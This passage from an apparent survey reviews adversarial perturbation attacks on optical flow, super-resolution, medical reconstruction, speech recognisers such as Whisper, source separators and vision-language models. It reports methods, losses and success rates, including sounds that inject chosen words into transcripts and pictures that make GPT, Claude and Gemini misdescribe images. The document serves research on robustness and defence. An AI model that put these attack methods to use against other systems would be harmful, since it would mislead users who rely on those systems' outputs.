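| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 |

The stripes did nearly as much damage to FlowNetC as the optimised patch did, which strongly supports the explanation. They did more damage to FlowNetS and FlowNet2 than the optimised patch did, so the optimiser had not found the worst patch for those networks. Low errors under an optimised patch can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

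A version of FlowNetC with more layers before the correlation layer, where each feature covers 103 by 103 pixels, had an error of 9.95 pixels without a patch and 13.08 with the stripes in the worst position. Schrodi and colleagues had also improved its training, so the architecture may not be the only reason for this result. Better evidence comes from the reverse test, in which they gave RAFT the early layers of FlowNetC, removed a second set of early layers, and trained it with RAFT's usual procedure. Its clean error rose only slightly, from 5.86 to 6.33, but its worst error with the stripes rose from 8.69 to 19.12. The stride explanation for weak frames in video models has not been tested in this way.

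Fixing the correlation layer does not protect against perturbations of the whole image. Using I-FGSM with a budget of 0.02, Schrodi and colleagues made flow networks output almost any motion they chose, including a flow map shaped like the number 42. They found that universal perturbations of that size did little damage and concluded that flow networks are safe from attackers who cannot access the images. That is a bold conclusion to draw from an attack that used only five steps of I-FGSM. Patch defences also need better tests. *Detection Defenses* (2023) introduced the first attacks on optical flow designed with knowledge of the defence, and describes defences that detect patches as "an empty promise" in its subtitle.

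### Enlarging pictures

Super-resolution networks fill in detail that a small picture lacks, so their task requires some sensitivity to the input. Choi and colleagues attacked eight of them with 50 steps of I-FGSM, using the difference between the clean and attacked outputs as the loss. The table gives the PSNR between those outputs on 100 photographs, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lower values mean more damage, and Choi and colleagues treat two images as visually identical above 30 dB.

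| Network attacked | Perturbation computed on it | Computed on CARN | Computed on RCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 9.57 dB | 15.24 dB | 18.94 dB |
| RRDB | 14.59 dB | 22.15 dB | 29.74 dB |
| 4PP-EUSR | 15.02 dB | 21.45 dB | 26.60 dB |
| RCAN | 15.89 dB | 23.83 dB | – |
| EDSR | 16.14 dB | 24.12 dB | 30.57 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 19.19 dB | 26.05 dB | 35.49 dB |
| CARN | 19.40 dB | – | 35.57 dB |
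| CARN-M | 26.66 dB | 33.51 dB | 40.46 dB |

How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the pair of networks. Perturbations computed on CARN visibly damaged the output of every other network except CARN-M, the smallest. Those computed on RCAN had little effect on half of the other networks. Larger networks tended to be more vulnerable, as the gap between EDSR and its smaller baseline version suggests.

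Training also affects how much a perturbation changes the output. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but ESRGAN's training favors sharp, natural-looking texture. The 5 dB gap between them means that ESRGAN's output changed about 1.8 times as much as RRDB's. A network trained to generate convincing texture seems to amplify the perturbation as if it were faint texture.

When Choi and colleagues perturbed only the central quarter of the picture, the outer part of ESRGAN's output also changed visibly. A universal perturbation worked too, though slightly less well than one computed for each picture.

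A targeted attack can change what the output picture appears to show. At a budget of 16/255, Choi and colleagues made a network turn an 87 into an 89, and all 20 viewers read it as 89. In another example, they tried to make a person's open eyes look closed, and 10 of 20 viewers thought they were. If the target were the true high-resolution picture, the same procedure would compute an amicable perturbation.

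Two simple defences recovered part of the lost image quality. Shrinking the input by one pixel and enlarging it again raised EDSR's PSNR from 16.14 to 25.01 dB, and averaging over flipped and rotated copies raised it to 23.47 dB. Choi and colleagues did not test either defence against an adaptive attack.

### The dispute over medical images

An MRI or CT scanner takes measurements y = Ax, where x is the image of the body and A describes the physics of the scanner, and software then reconstructs x from y. Taking fewer measurements makes a scan faster, but leaves many images that fit the same data. Classical software chooses among them by a fixed rule. Total-variation (TV) minimisation, for example, picks the image with the least total difference between neighbouring pixels. Neural networks learn from earlier scans which images are likely.

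Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods. They looked for a perturbation r of the image that maximises

½‖f(y + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where p is either the true image or the network's original output, and λ sets the penalty for a larger perturbation. Against Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, a perturbation too faint to see produced false structures that a doctor might take for real ones. Against AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, they perturbed the measurements, and a small heart symbol they had added to the scan gradually disappeared from the output.

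They also tested changes that are not adversarial. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost every letter and card symbol they added to the image. Three of the networks produced worse images when given more measurements than in training, although extra data should help. Deep MRI kept the added details and improved with more data.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In every kind of problem they studied, they found networks at least as robust to adversarial perturbations as TV minimisation. For a suitable classical method, theory guarantees an error of at most Cη when the noise in the measurements has size η, so C limits the amplification. No such guarantee existed for the networks, so Genzel and colleagues estimated their worst errors by attacking them:

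maximise ‖f(y + e) − x‖₂, subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

They repeated the attack at different values of η to see how fast the error grows. They also attacked TV minimisation itself, which meant computing gradients through its optimisation procedure.

| | Antun and colleagues | Genzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Six existing designs | More than 25, all trained for the study |
| Limit on the perturbation | A penalty on its size | A fixed maximum size |
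| Test of the classical method | A perturbation computed on the network | A perturbation computed on the classical method |
| Main evidence | Images side by side | Error at each perturbation size |

The third row explains much of the disagreement. Antun and colleagues showed that a perturbation computed on a network does not transfer to a classical method. This proves the image was still recoverable, so the network was at fault, but it does not show how unstable the classical method is under the perturbation that is worst for it. When Genzel and colleagues attacked TV minimisation directly, adversarial perturbations damaged it more than random noise of the same size did. Their comparison somewhat favoured the classical method, because they gave it the size of the perturbation. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* describes another study that found classical methods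 sensitive to these problems too.

Genzel and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the earlier networks were trained without noise. They found that training on noiseless data can make a network unstable, and that adding random noise to the training measurements largely prevents this. Missing noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP failed even though its training data contained added noise. The two sets of results are compatible, since Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable. Some networks are dangerously unstable, but careful training can produce others that are about as stable as TV minimisation.

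Later theory concerns how much any network can achieve. Suppose two scans differ only by a lesion of size 10, but the scanner captures so little of it that their measurements differ by 0.1. If a network reconstructs both scans with an error of at most 1, its two outputs must differ by at least 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so it amplifies the difference between the measurements by a factor of at least 8/0.1 = 80. If the network never amplifies a difference by more than a factor of 5, its outputs can differ by at most 0.5. The two errors must then add up to at least 9.5, so at least one reconstruction is wrong by 4.75 or more, and the network either misses the lesion or invents one.

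The argument applies to every reconstruction method, including classical ones, unless such pairs of images do not occur in practice. Classical theory assumes they do not when it requires images to be simple in some mathematical sense. The argument also fits Antun and colleagues' observation that networks very stable to tiny perturbations tended to lose small details, and vice versa. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, another review, reports a general result that no method can combine perfect accuracy, perfect stability and freedom from invented detail.

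*Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) states that it appears impossible to compute highly accurate solutions stably with deep learning, even for linear problems. It also proves that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is strong. This may help reconcile the two sides, since a network trained on noisy measurements learns not to rely on differences smaller than the noise.

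None of these experiments measures how often patients would receive a misleading scan. Few people have both the motive and the access to tamper with a scanner's raw data, so the practical worry is a harmful perturbation that arises by accident, from a faulty part or a slight movement. Antun and colleagues say that such events may be rare and that only large statistical tests could show whether they are. Genzel and colleagues' networks coped well with random noise, which is some reassurance about ordinary measurement error but not about faults with a regular pattern.

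### Weather forecasts

Many AI weather models predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step, so errors can compound. If each step multiplies an error by 1.3, the error grows almost 14-fold in ten steps. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) applies adversarial perturbations to weather forecasting, where the attacker alters weather observations instead of pixels. Researchers had earlier attacked forecasts of solar power.

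High amplification is hard to interpret here because the atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, so a large change in the forecast after a tiny change in the observations may be correct. Running a conventional physics-based model on the same altered observations would help identify the cause. If both models forecast the same storm, the attacker has exploited the atmosphere's own sensitivity, but if only the AI model does, the fault lies in what it has learned. As in the medical dispute, a perturbation computed on one model would not show the other's worst case, so a full comparison would have to attack both.

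## Can perturbations fool models that listen?

Attackers can make a speech recogniser output a sentence of their choice while people hear something else. They can't compare the transcript value by value with a target, as they can with a fixed-size depth map or reconstructed scan, because a transcript can have any length and the recording doesn't mark which moment belongs to which letter. Researchers took longer to make the perturbation hard to hear, and longer still to make an attack work when a loudspeaker plays it in a real room.

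A perturbation can change many values in a recording. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, ten seconds of sound contain 160,000 numbers, slightly more than the single video frame in the one-frame attack. But people can hear a faint hiss in a silent passage and not under a loud voice, so the size of the largest change predicts what they notice less reliably than it does for pictures.

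### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the transcript, so the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

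Many sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase t is the sum over all of them:

Pr(t) = Σ_π Πᵢ pᵢ(πᵢ)

Here π is a sequence that reduces to t, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of its symbol in frame i. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with probability 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank. Three sequences reduce to the transcript "a", with probabilities 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, so the transcript's probability is 0.84. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers use in training. The loss changes smoothly with the sound, so an attacker can lower it for a phrase nobody spoke without deciding in advance where each letter should go.

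The attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), subject to 20 log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|) ≤ τ

τ limits how loud the perturbation's loudest sample can be relative to the speech's loudest sample, in decibels. Each time the attack finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and searches again, until it can't find a quieter one.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong phrases for each. The attack produced an exact match to the chosen phrase every time, with an average perturbation level of −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's largest sample is about 3% of the speech's largest sample. At the loud end of the range, −15 dB, it is about 18%.

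A second loss, which ignores letters that are already right, lowered the average perturbation to −38 dB. But it guaranteed the exact target transcript only if the recogniser picks the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts, the output was often close to the target but not identical. Making the recogniser output nothing was easier, requiring a perturbation of less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence required −20 dB.

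FGSM did not work for targeted attacks on speech. A step in its direction lowers the loss at first, but the loss stops falling well before the target phrase appears. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the linear approximation, which works well for images, fails here. FGSM could still cause untargeted errors.

None of these perturbations worked when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone. Even weak random noise removed the effect. Optimising a perturbation to withstand such noise made it about 10 dB louder, and optimising it to withstand MP3 compression made it about 15 dB louder.

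### Hiding the perturbation under speech

Most listeners could hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which the pair had described as nearly inaudible. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) played single recordings to people recruited online. Listeners reported noise in 66% of the recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and in 19% of clean ones.

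Qin and colleagues hid the perturbation with frequency masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Their method cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and finds the peaks in each window's spectrum. From these it calculates a masking threshold θ(k), the level below which people cannot hear an added sound at frequency k. The attack then minimises

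L(f(x + δ), t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. If the threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation at 46 dB adds 6 to the sum and one at 35 dB adds nothing. The perturbation can therefore be strong wherever the speech covers it.

Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, so the attack first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence. It then drops the size limit and pushes the perturbation below the masking threshold, raising α while the perturbation still produces the target sentence and lowering α when it doesn't.

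The target was Lingvo, a network with an encoder that turns sound into features and a decoder that turns those features into a transcript. All 1,000 attacks on recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, produced the attacker's chosen sentence exactly. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without error.

Listeners reported noise in 23% of the masked recordings and 19% of the clean ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. When they could compare a masked recording with its original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The perturbation is therefore hard to hear but not completely inaudible. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had already used the hearing model behind MP3 compression to attack a recogniser of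 an older design, and also reports much less audible noise.

### Simulated rooms and real ones

A room adds echoes to every sound, and its impulse response describes the echoes of a single click. Adding up delayed and weakened copies of a recording according to this response approximates what a microphone in the room would pick up. Qin and colleagues simulated a random room at each optimization step and computed the gradient through it, much as attacks on stop signs average over viewpoints.

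In 100 new simulated rooms, neither the 2018 attack nor the masked one succeeded. Perturbations optimised for rooms succeeded 63 to 65% of the time, and adding masking reduced this to 50%. Masking also hid the perturbations less well here. Listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of clean ones. The perturbations still did not work fully in real rooms.

Qin and colleagues describe an attack by Yakura and Sakuma that survived real playback, but only with phrases of two or three words and often with a much louder perturbation. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) later combined masking and room responses in one optimisation in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. Robustness and imperceptibility still conflict, however. Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*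 that people can typically hear attacks that work through the air.

### Large speech models

Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, was trained on about 680,000 hours of recordings and copes well with ordinary noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether it also resists adversarial perturbations. They measured the loudness of a perturbation by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the ratio of the speech's total energy to the perturbation's. At 40 dB, the speech has 10,000 times as much energy as the perturbation. The table gives the multilingual models' word error rates on 75 LibriSpeech recordings and includes results for white noise as loud as the speech for comparison. The last column gives the success rate of a targeted attack on 17 recordings.

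| Whisper model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% | 82.3% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 76.5% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 64.7% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82.4% |

For every model, the perturbation at 40 dB caused more errors than white noise with 10,000 times its energy. Error rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Larger models resist the perturbation better, but the scale of Whisper's training data does not seem to explain this. A transformer trained only on LibriSpeech had an error rate of 63.2% at 40 dB, close to that of the small Whisper model, which is similar in size.

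The targeted results are less certain. They come from only 17 recordings, so each one changes the success rate by about 6 percentage points. Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes above 30 dB, but they report an average of 26.6 dB for the large model, so they cannot have applied that limit throughout.

Multilingual Whisper models identify the language before they transcribe, and this step is another weak point. At 45 dB, attacking only this step raised the medium model's error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in its training data. A universal version of the attack added 20 to 40 percentage points to the error rate in every language tested.

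Whisper stops transcribing when its decoder outputs a special end-of-transcript token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes the decoder output this token first. They optimised 0.64 seconds of audio (10,240 samples) to play before any speech, limiting its amplitude to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. On new LibriSpeech recordings, the sound left 97.8% to 99.7% of transcripts empty, depending on which of eight Whisper models they attacked. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

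The few recordings that the models still transcribed were long. For the medium model, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the others, and even their transcripts were missing many words. The same sounds worked on more than 92% of recordings from three other English collections. They were less reliable when the models translated speech into English. The tiny model's sound blocked at least 94% of translations, but the medium model's blocked only 10 to 51%, depending on the language.

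*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) extended this idea to 13 open models from four families. Prepending a universal sound of about one second added the words "Give me a wrong answer" to the start of the transcript in 92 to 100% of cases. On eight encoder-decoder models, other sounds replaced the whole transcript with a chosen sentence in 84 to 99.6% of cases. These sounds make the decoder write the sentence and then the end token, so it never transcribes the real speech. CTC models have no such decoder, and a short sound mostly affects the frames near it.

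This attack also works through the air, because the sound doesn't have to be masked by speech or synchronised with it. Liu and colleagues optimised the sound over room echoes, noise and random pauses, and made it resemble a phone notification or a car horn. In an office and a flat, the attack added the chosen words to the transcript 84 to 95% of the time and replaced the transcript 85 to 97% of the time. In a moving car, the rates were 73 to 83%. The indoor tests favoured the attacker because the loudspeaker was only 10 or 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. Listeners rated the naturalness of the sounds at 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for genuine background sounds.

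In one demonstration, a voice assistant that uses Whisper answered "Albuquerque" when the added words preceded a question about the capital of the United States. Zoom's transcription of the same conversation contained only the question. This shows only that the attack did not affect Zoom's recogniser, although Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that people would not notice the sound.

### Do the attacks transfer between models?

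Perturbations designed to produce a chosen sentence rarely transfer between models. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites tests on DeepSpeech2 in which they failed to transfer even between models that differed only in the random seed used for training. According to *SoK* (2021), a survey with its own experiments, more than 17,000 perturbed recordings computed on one DeepSpeech model failed on nine others. With the survey's own attack, which was designed to be more robust, five of ten spoken commands transferred at a moderate noise level.

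*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) suggests that targeted perturbations usually fail to transfer between speech recognisers because the target is so precise. An attack on CIFAR-10 aims for one of ten labels, whereas English has about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five words. The paper reports that targeted perturbations do transfer between recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech.

Precision cannot be the whole explanation. An empty transcript is about the simplest possible target, yet when Raina and colleagues tested sounds made to attack one Whisper model on another, none of the six pairings produced an empty transcript for any recording. They point out that a word sounds the same regardless of the model, but the end token has no sound of its own. Each attack therefore finds a sound that only its own model treats as the end.

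Untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones, mainly between similar models. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations computed on one CTC model raised another's word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but the small Whisper model stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean error rate of 4%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer from small Whisper to the tiny and large versions, using recordings that people could still transcribe with an error rate of 5.47%. An older black-box attack, from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), transferred well between very different systems. When computed on a Google telephone model, the hardest recogniser to fool, it worked on every other recogniser at least 42% of the time.

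Audio-language models, which respond to sound with free text, usually begin with a separate audio encoder. *SoundBreak* (2026) altered only the sound to attack models that combine sound, video and text. Attacks on the encoder's features worked best, with a success rate of 89% on one set of questions for VideoLLaMA2, but the perturbations transferred poorly to models with other architectures. Perturbations might transfer more easily between models that share an encoder. Qwen2-Audio uses the encoder of a large Whisper model, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a universal targeted attack that needs gradients only from this encoder.

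### Splitting a song into voices and instruments

Source separation takes a mixture, such as a song, and recovers the vocals, drums and other parts. Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on audio source separation*, computed perturbations that maximise

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂² − λC(δ)

The first term compares the output with the model's own earlier output, so the attacker doesn't need the true vocals. The penalty C divides the perturbation's strength by the music's in each short stretch of time. This lets the perturbation be strong in loud passages and keeps it weak in quiet ones, without the attacker having to calculate a masking threshold.

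They attacked the vocals in two open-source separators, Demucs and Open-Unmix, and measured quality by signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels. The perturbed song had an SDR of about 37 dB relative to the original. The attack lowered the SDR of Demucs's vocals by 5.83 dB, making the distortion nearly four times as strong relative to the voice, and that of Open-Unmix's by 2.66 dB. Adding the same perturbation directly to the separated vocals lowered their SDR by at most 0.03 dB, so nearly all the damage came from the networks amplifying it. The singing became fainter or other instruments leaked in, but no unrelated noise appeared. FGSM was again weak and reduced Open-Unmix's SDR by only about 0.4 dB.

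Twelve listeners tried to tell perturbed songs from the originals. They were right 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for perturbations made with the new penalty, and 75.9% of the time for equally damaging ones made with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty.

| Computed on | Tested on | Loss in vocal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | Demucs | 5.83 dB |
| Demucs | Demucs trained on extra data | 1.20 dB |
| Demucs | TasNet | 0.52 dB |
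| Demucs | Open-Unmix | 0.19 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Open-Unmix | 2.66 dB |
| Open-Unmix | Demucs | 0.33 dB |

Takahashi and colleagues suggest that musicians could use such perturbations to stop others from extracting their vocals. Because the perturbations transfer so little between models, they would protect a song only against separators the musician had planned for. The opposite use is more practical, since someone who wants the separation to succeed can choose the model. *Amicable examples for informed source separation* (2021) computes perturbations that improve the separation.

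### Defences

Adding random noise to the input disrupts many perturbations, but it also harms the transcription of clean speech. When Olivier and Raj tried this on the base Whisper model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the word error rate under a 40 dB attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised the rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Both error rates were higher with stronger noise. Olivier and Raj do not describe adapting the attack to the defence, so an adaptive attack might do more damage.

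White noise barely weakens the *GhostPrefix* sounds, since the optimisation already included it. Liu and colleagues found that playing short clicks or claps over the sound lowered the success rate noticeably, though they give no figures. An attacker could include clicks in the optimisation too. Liu and colleagues also propose comparing the first second of many recordings, because a universal sound will recur. This detector could raise false alarms over real notification tones.

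Adversarial training is the most dependable defence for image models, but there is less evidence that it works for audio models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that its perturbations still transferred between Whisper models when the target model was adversarially trained or filtered its input.

Because transfer is poor, another defence is to run several different recognisers and compare their transcripts. A muting attack would show up as an empty transcript from one and a full transcript from another. Raina and colleagues tried to get around this by optimising one sound on several English Whisper models together. The best sound silenced two of them, on 98% and 99% of recordings, but none silenced three. However, each extra recogniser adds its full computation, and Raina and colleagues note that most deployed systems use only one.

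## Can perturbations fool models that answer questions or act?

A question about a picture can have many acceptable answers, and a robot can reach the same cup by many paths, whereas a recording has one correct transcript. An attacker therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before choosing a loss. That definition also affects the reported results, since attacks on commercial models succeed most of the time when judged leniently but mostly fail when judged strictly.

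### Questions about images

A vision-language model combines an image encoder, which turns a picture into features, with a language model, which takes those features and the user's question and writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, using its weights. Their loss adds up over the tokens of the correct answer:

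L = −Σₗ log p(yₗ | y₁, ..., yₗ₋₁, z, x + δ)

Here z is the text prompt and yₗ is the l-th token of the answer. Raising L makes the correct answer unlikely. An attacker can also choose a sentence and make it likely by lowering the same sum for that sentence. This is harder because every token in the sentence has to become likely, while a single unlikely token is enough to spoil an answer. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model gives the whole answer with probability 0.36. Cutting the last token's probability to 0.01 reduces this to about 0.007.

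The table shows the results of untargeted attacks after 500 steps on 1,000 examples from each of four test sets. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in human-written captions. It has no upper limit, and captions shuffled at random between pictures score about 3.

| Test | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
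| OK-VQA questions (accuracy) | 34.72% | 1.92% | 1.14% |
| VizWiz questions (accuracy) | 17.94% | 3.05% | 2.06% |

At 1/255, which changes each pixel value by at most one level, the attack made the model write "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of pictures. At 4/255, it did so for all of them. The attack produced a longer sentence about vaccine side effects for only 4% of pictures at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. Low rates at 1/255 are partly due to how long the attack ran. In a separate test on 100 pictures, targeted success rose from 12% after 100 steps to 83% after 5,000.

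Schlarmann and Hein considered an honest user who asks about a picture that someone else has tampered with. (Perturbed pictures can also get past a model's safety training, but there the attacker is usually the user.) This user may ask anything, and an attack that makes the model give one particular sentence can fail when the question changes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) presents a white-box attack on Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, that doesn't depend on the question. The attacker picks a second picture, say of a cat when the original shows a dog. Qwen3-VL represents each small block of a picture as a visual token. The attack perturbs the original so that each of its tokens is as similar as possible, by cosine similarity, to the token at the same position in the second picture. The language model receives no other information about the picture,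 so it should answer any question as if it had been given the picture of the cat.

Their test required the model to name the cat as the main object, confirm that there was a cat and deny that there was a dog. The model met all three requirements for 8.7% of 469 pairs of pictures at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. A sentence-forcing attack levelled off at about 24% from 4/255 onwards, and was especially bad at making the model deny the original object. Many failed attempts partly worked. At 4/255, the model confirmed the new object in 80.6% of pairs, but its answers often mixed the two pictures. Even some complete successes mixed them, including one in which the model described the second picture's tabby cat lying on the first picture's sunlit stone steps. A language model judged all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare its judgements with people's.

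Training the encoder to resist perturbations helps protect these models, as it does image classifiers. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted attacks on LLaVA, another open model, succeed almost every time with the original encoder. An encoder trained for robustness resisted some attacks at smaller budgets, but attacks largely succeeded at 8/255. With the paper's own training method, the model resisted targeted attacks and still produced good captions.

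### Videos sampled a few frames at a time

Video-language models usually process only a small sample of a video's frames. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If a model samples eight of them and an attacker alters one frame without knowing which eight, the model will process the altered frame less than 3% of the time.

*FMM-Attack* (2024), the first attack on video-based language models, made them write nonsense or wrong descriptions by perturbing fewer than 20% of the frames, which it chose using optical flow. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* tested this attack on Video-LLaMA and found that the model often did not sample the chosen frames. The attack succeeded more often when more of the sampled frames were perturbed. Perturbing the whole video also transferred better to other models, which sample frames differently.

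Video may be easier to attack than still pictures when the attacker knows how the model samples frames. Zhang and colleagues achieved a strict success rate of 35.9% on video with a budget of only 1/255, at which their attack on still pictures almost never succeeded. They used 128 pairs of five-second clips, sampled at two frames per second. The clips and pictures came from different collections, so the gap may not be due to video itself. The number of sampled frames doesn't explain the gap, since success at 2/255 varied by less than 8% between sampling rates of 0.5 and 4 frames per second. The attack altered only the sampled frames, so a model run at another rate could receive clean ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the perturbation survives re-encoding, and ordinary video compression can easily change a pixel value by more than one level.

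An attacker who doesn't know which frames a model samples can perturb every frame, but this takes a lot of computation for a long video. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network that produces each frame's perturbation in a single pass. They computed the training gradients on a small open model and tested the perturbations, at 16/255, on five open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. On videos of 30 seconds to six minutes, they report an average improvement of 22.8% over the best earlier attacks. That figure compares attacks and doesn't measure how often the models gave wrong answers.

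### Why text is different

These attacks change the picture but not the question, because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel value from 120 to 121. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers shows which direction raises the loss, but a small step in that direction usually produces numbers that match no token. The attacker has to replace whole letters or words and find out which replacements fool the model. The number of replacements is a poor measure of the size of the change. Changing "the brakes are now safe" to "the brakes are not safe" alters one letter and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A "small" change to text therefore has to be one that preserves the meaning, and a person or another model has to judge whether it does. The success rate of a text attack depends on how strict that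 judge is, so readers cannot compare it directly with an image attack's success rate at a given pixel budget.

### Transfer to closed models

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not release the models' weights, so attackers usually compute perturbations on open models and rely on transfer. The strongest recent results come from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Like Zhang and colleagues, they push the features of one picture towards those of another, but they do this on five open models at once. The attack matches both overall features and groups of local features. At each of 300 steps, it also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance, which makes the perturbation less dependent on the details of any one model. Without this variation, average success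 in a smaller test fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

Each closed model then described the perturbed picture and the second picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and Jia and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.5 as successes. The table shows their August 2026 results on 1,000 pairs of pictures at 16/255.

| Closed model | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack | New attack fails |
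|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% | 18.8% |

Older methods transferred far less often. One of them, AnyAttack, succeeded on 0.6% of the same pairs across six slightly older commercial models, compared with 75.0% for the new attack. AnyAttack's low success rate also shows that unrelated pictures rarely pass the 0.5 threshold by chance.

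But 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since two descriptions can reach it by sharing a main subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results at 0.9, where its attack succeeded on only 3.3 to 15.0% of pairs for versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini. The attack and the models differ from those of Jia and colleagues, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Still, the two results together suggest that an attacker can often make a closed model report the wrong main subject but can seldom make it describe the second picture closely.

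Newer closed models are not consistently harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks that alter both a picture and its caption, and found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. But *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the later Claude 4.7.

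The protection these failures offer depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose each perturbed picture has a 60% chance of working and the attacker can test candidates on the closed model first. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would work about 99% of the time. Attempts that vary one picture probably aren't independent, but an attacker who can use any picture can keep the ones that work. An attacker who needs a particular picture to work at the first attempt, or needs the model to make a precise statement, has much worse odds.

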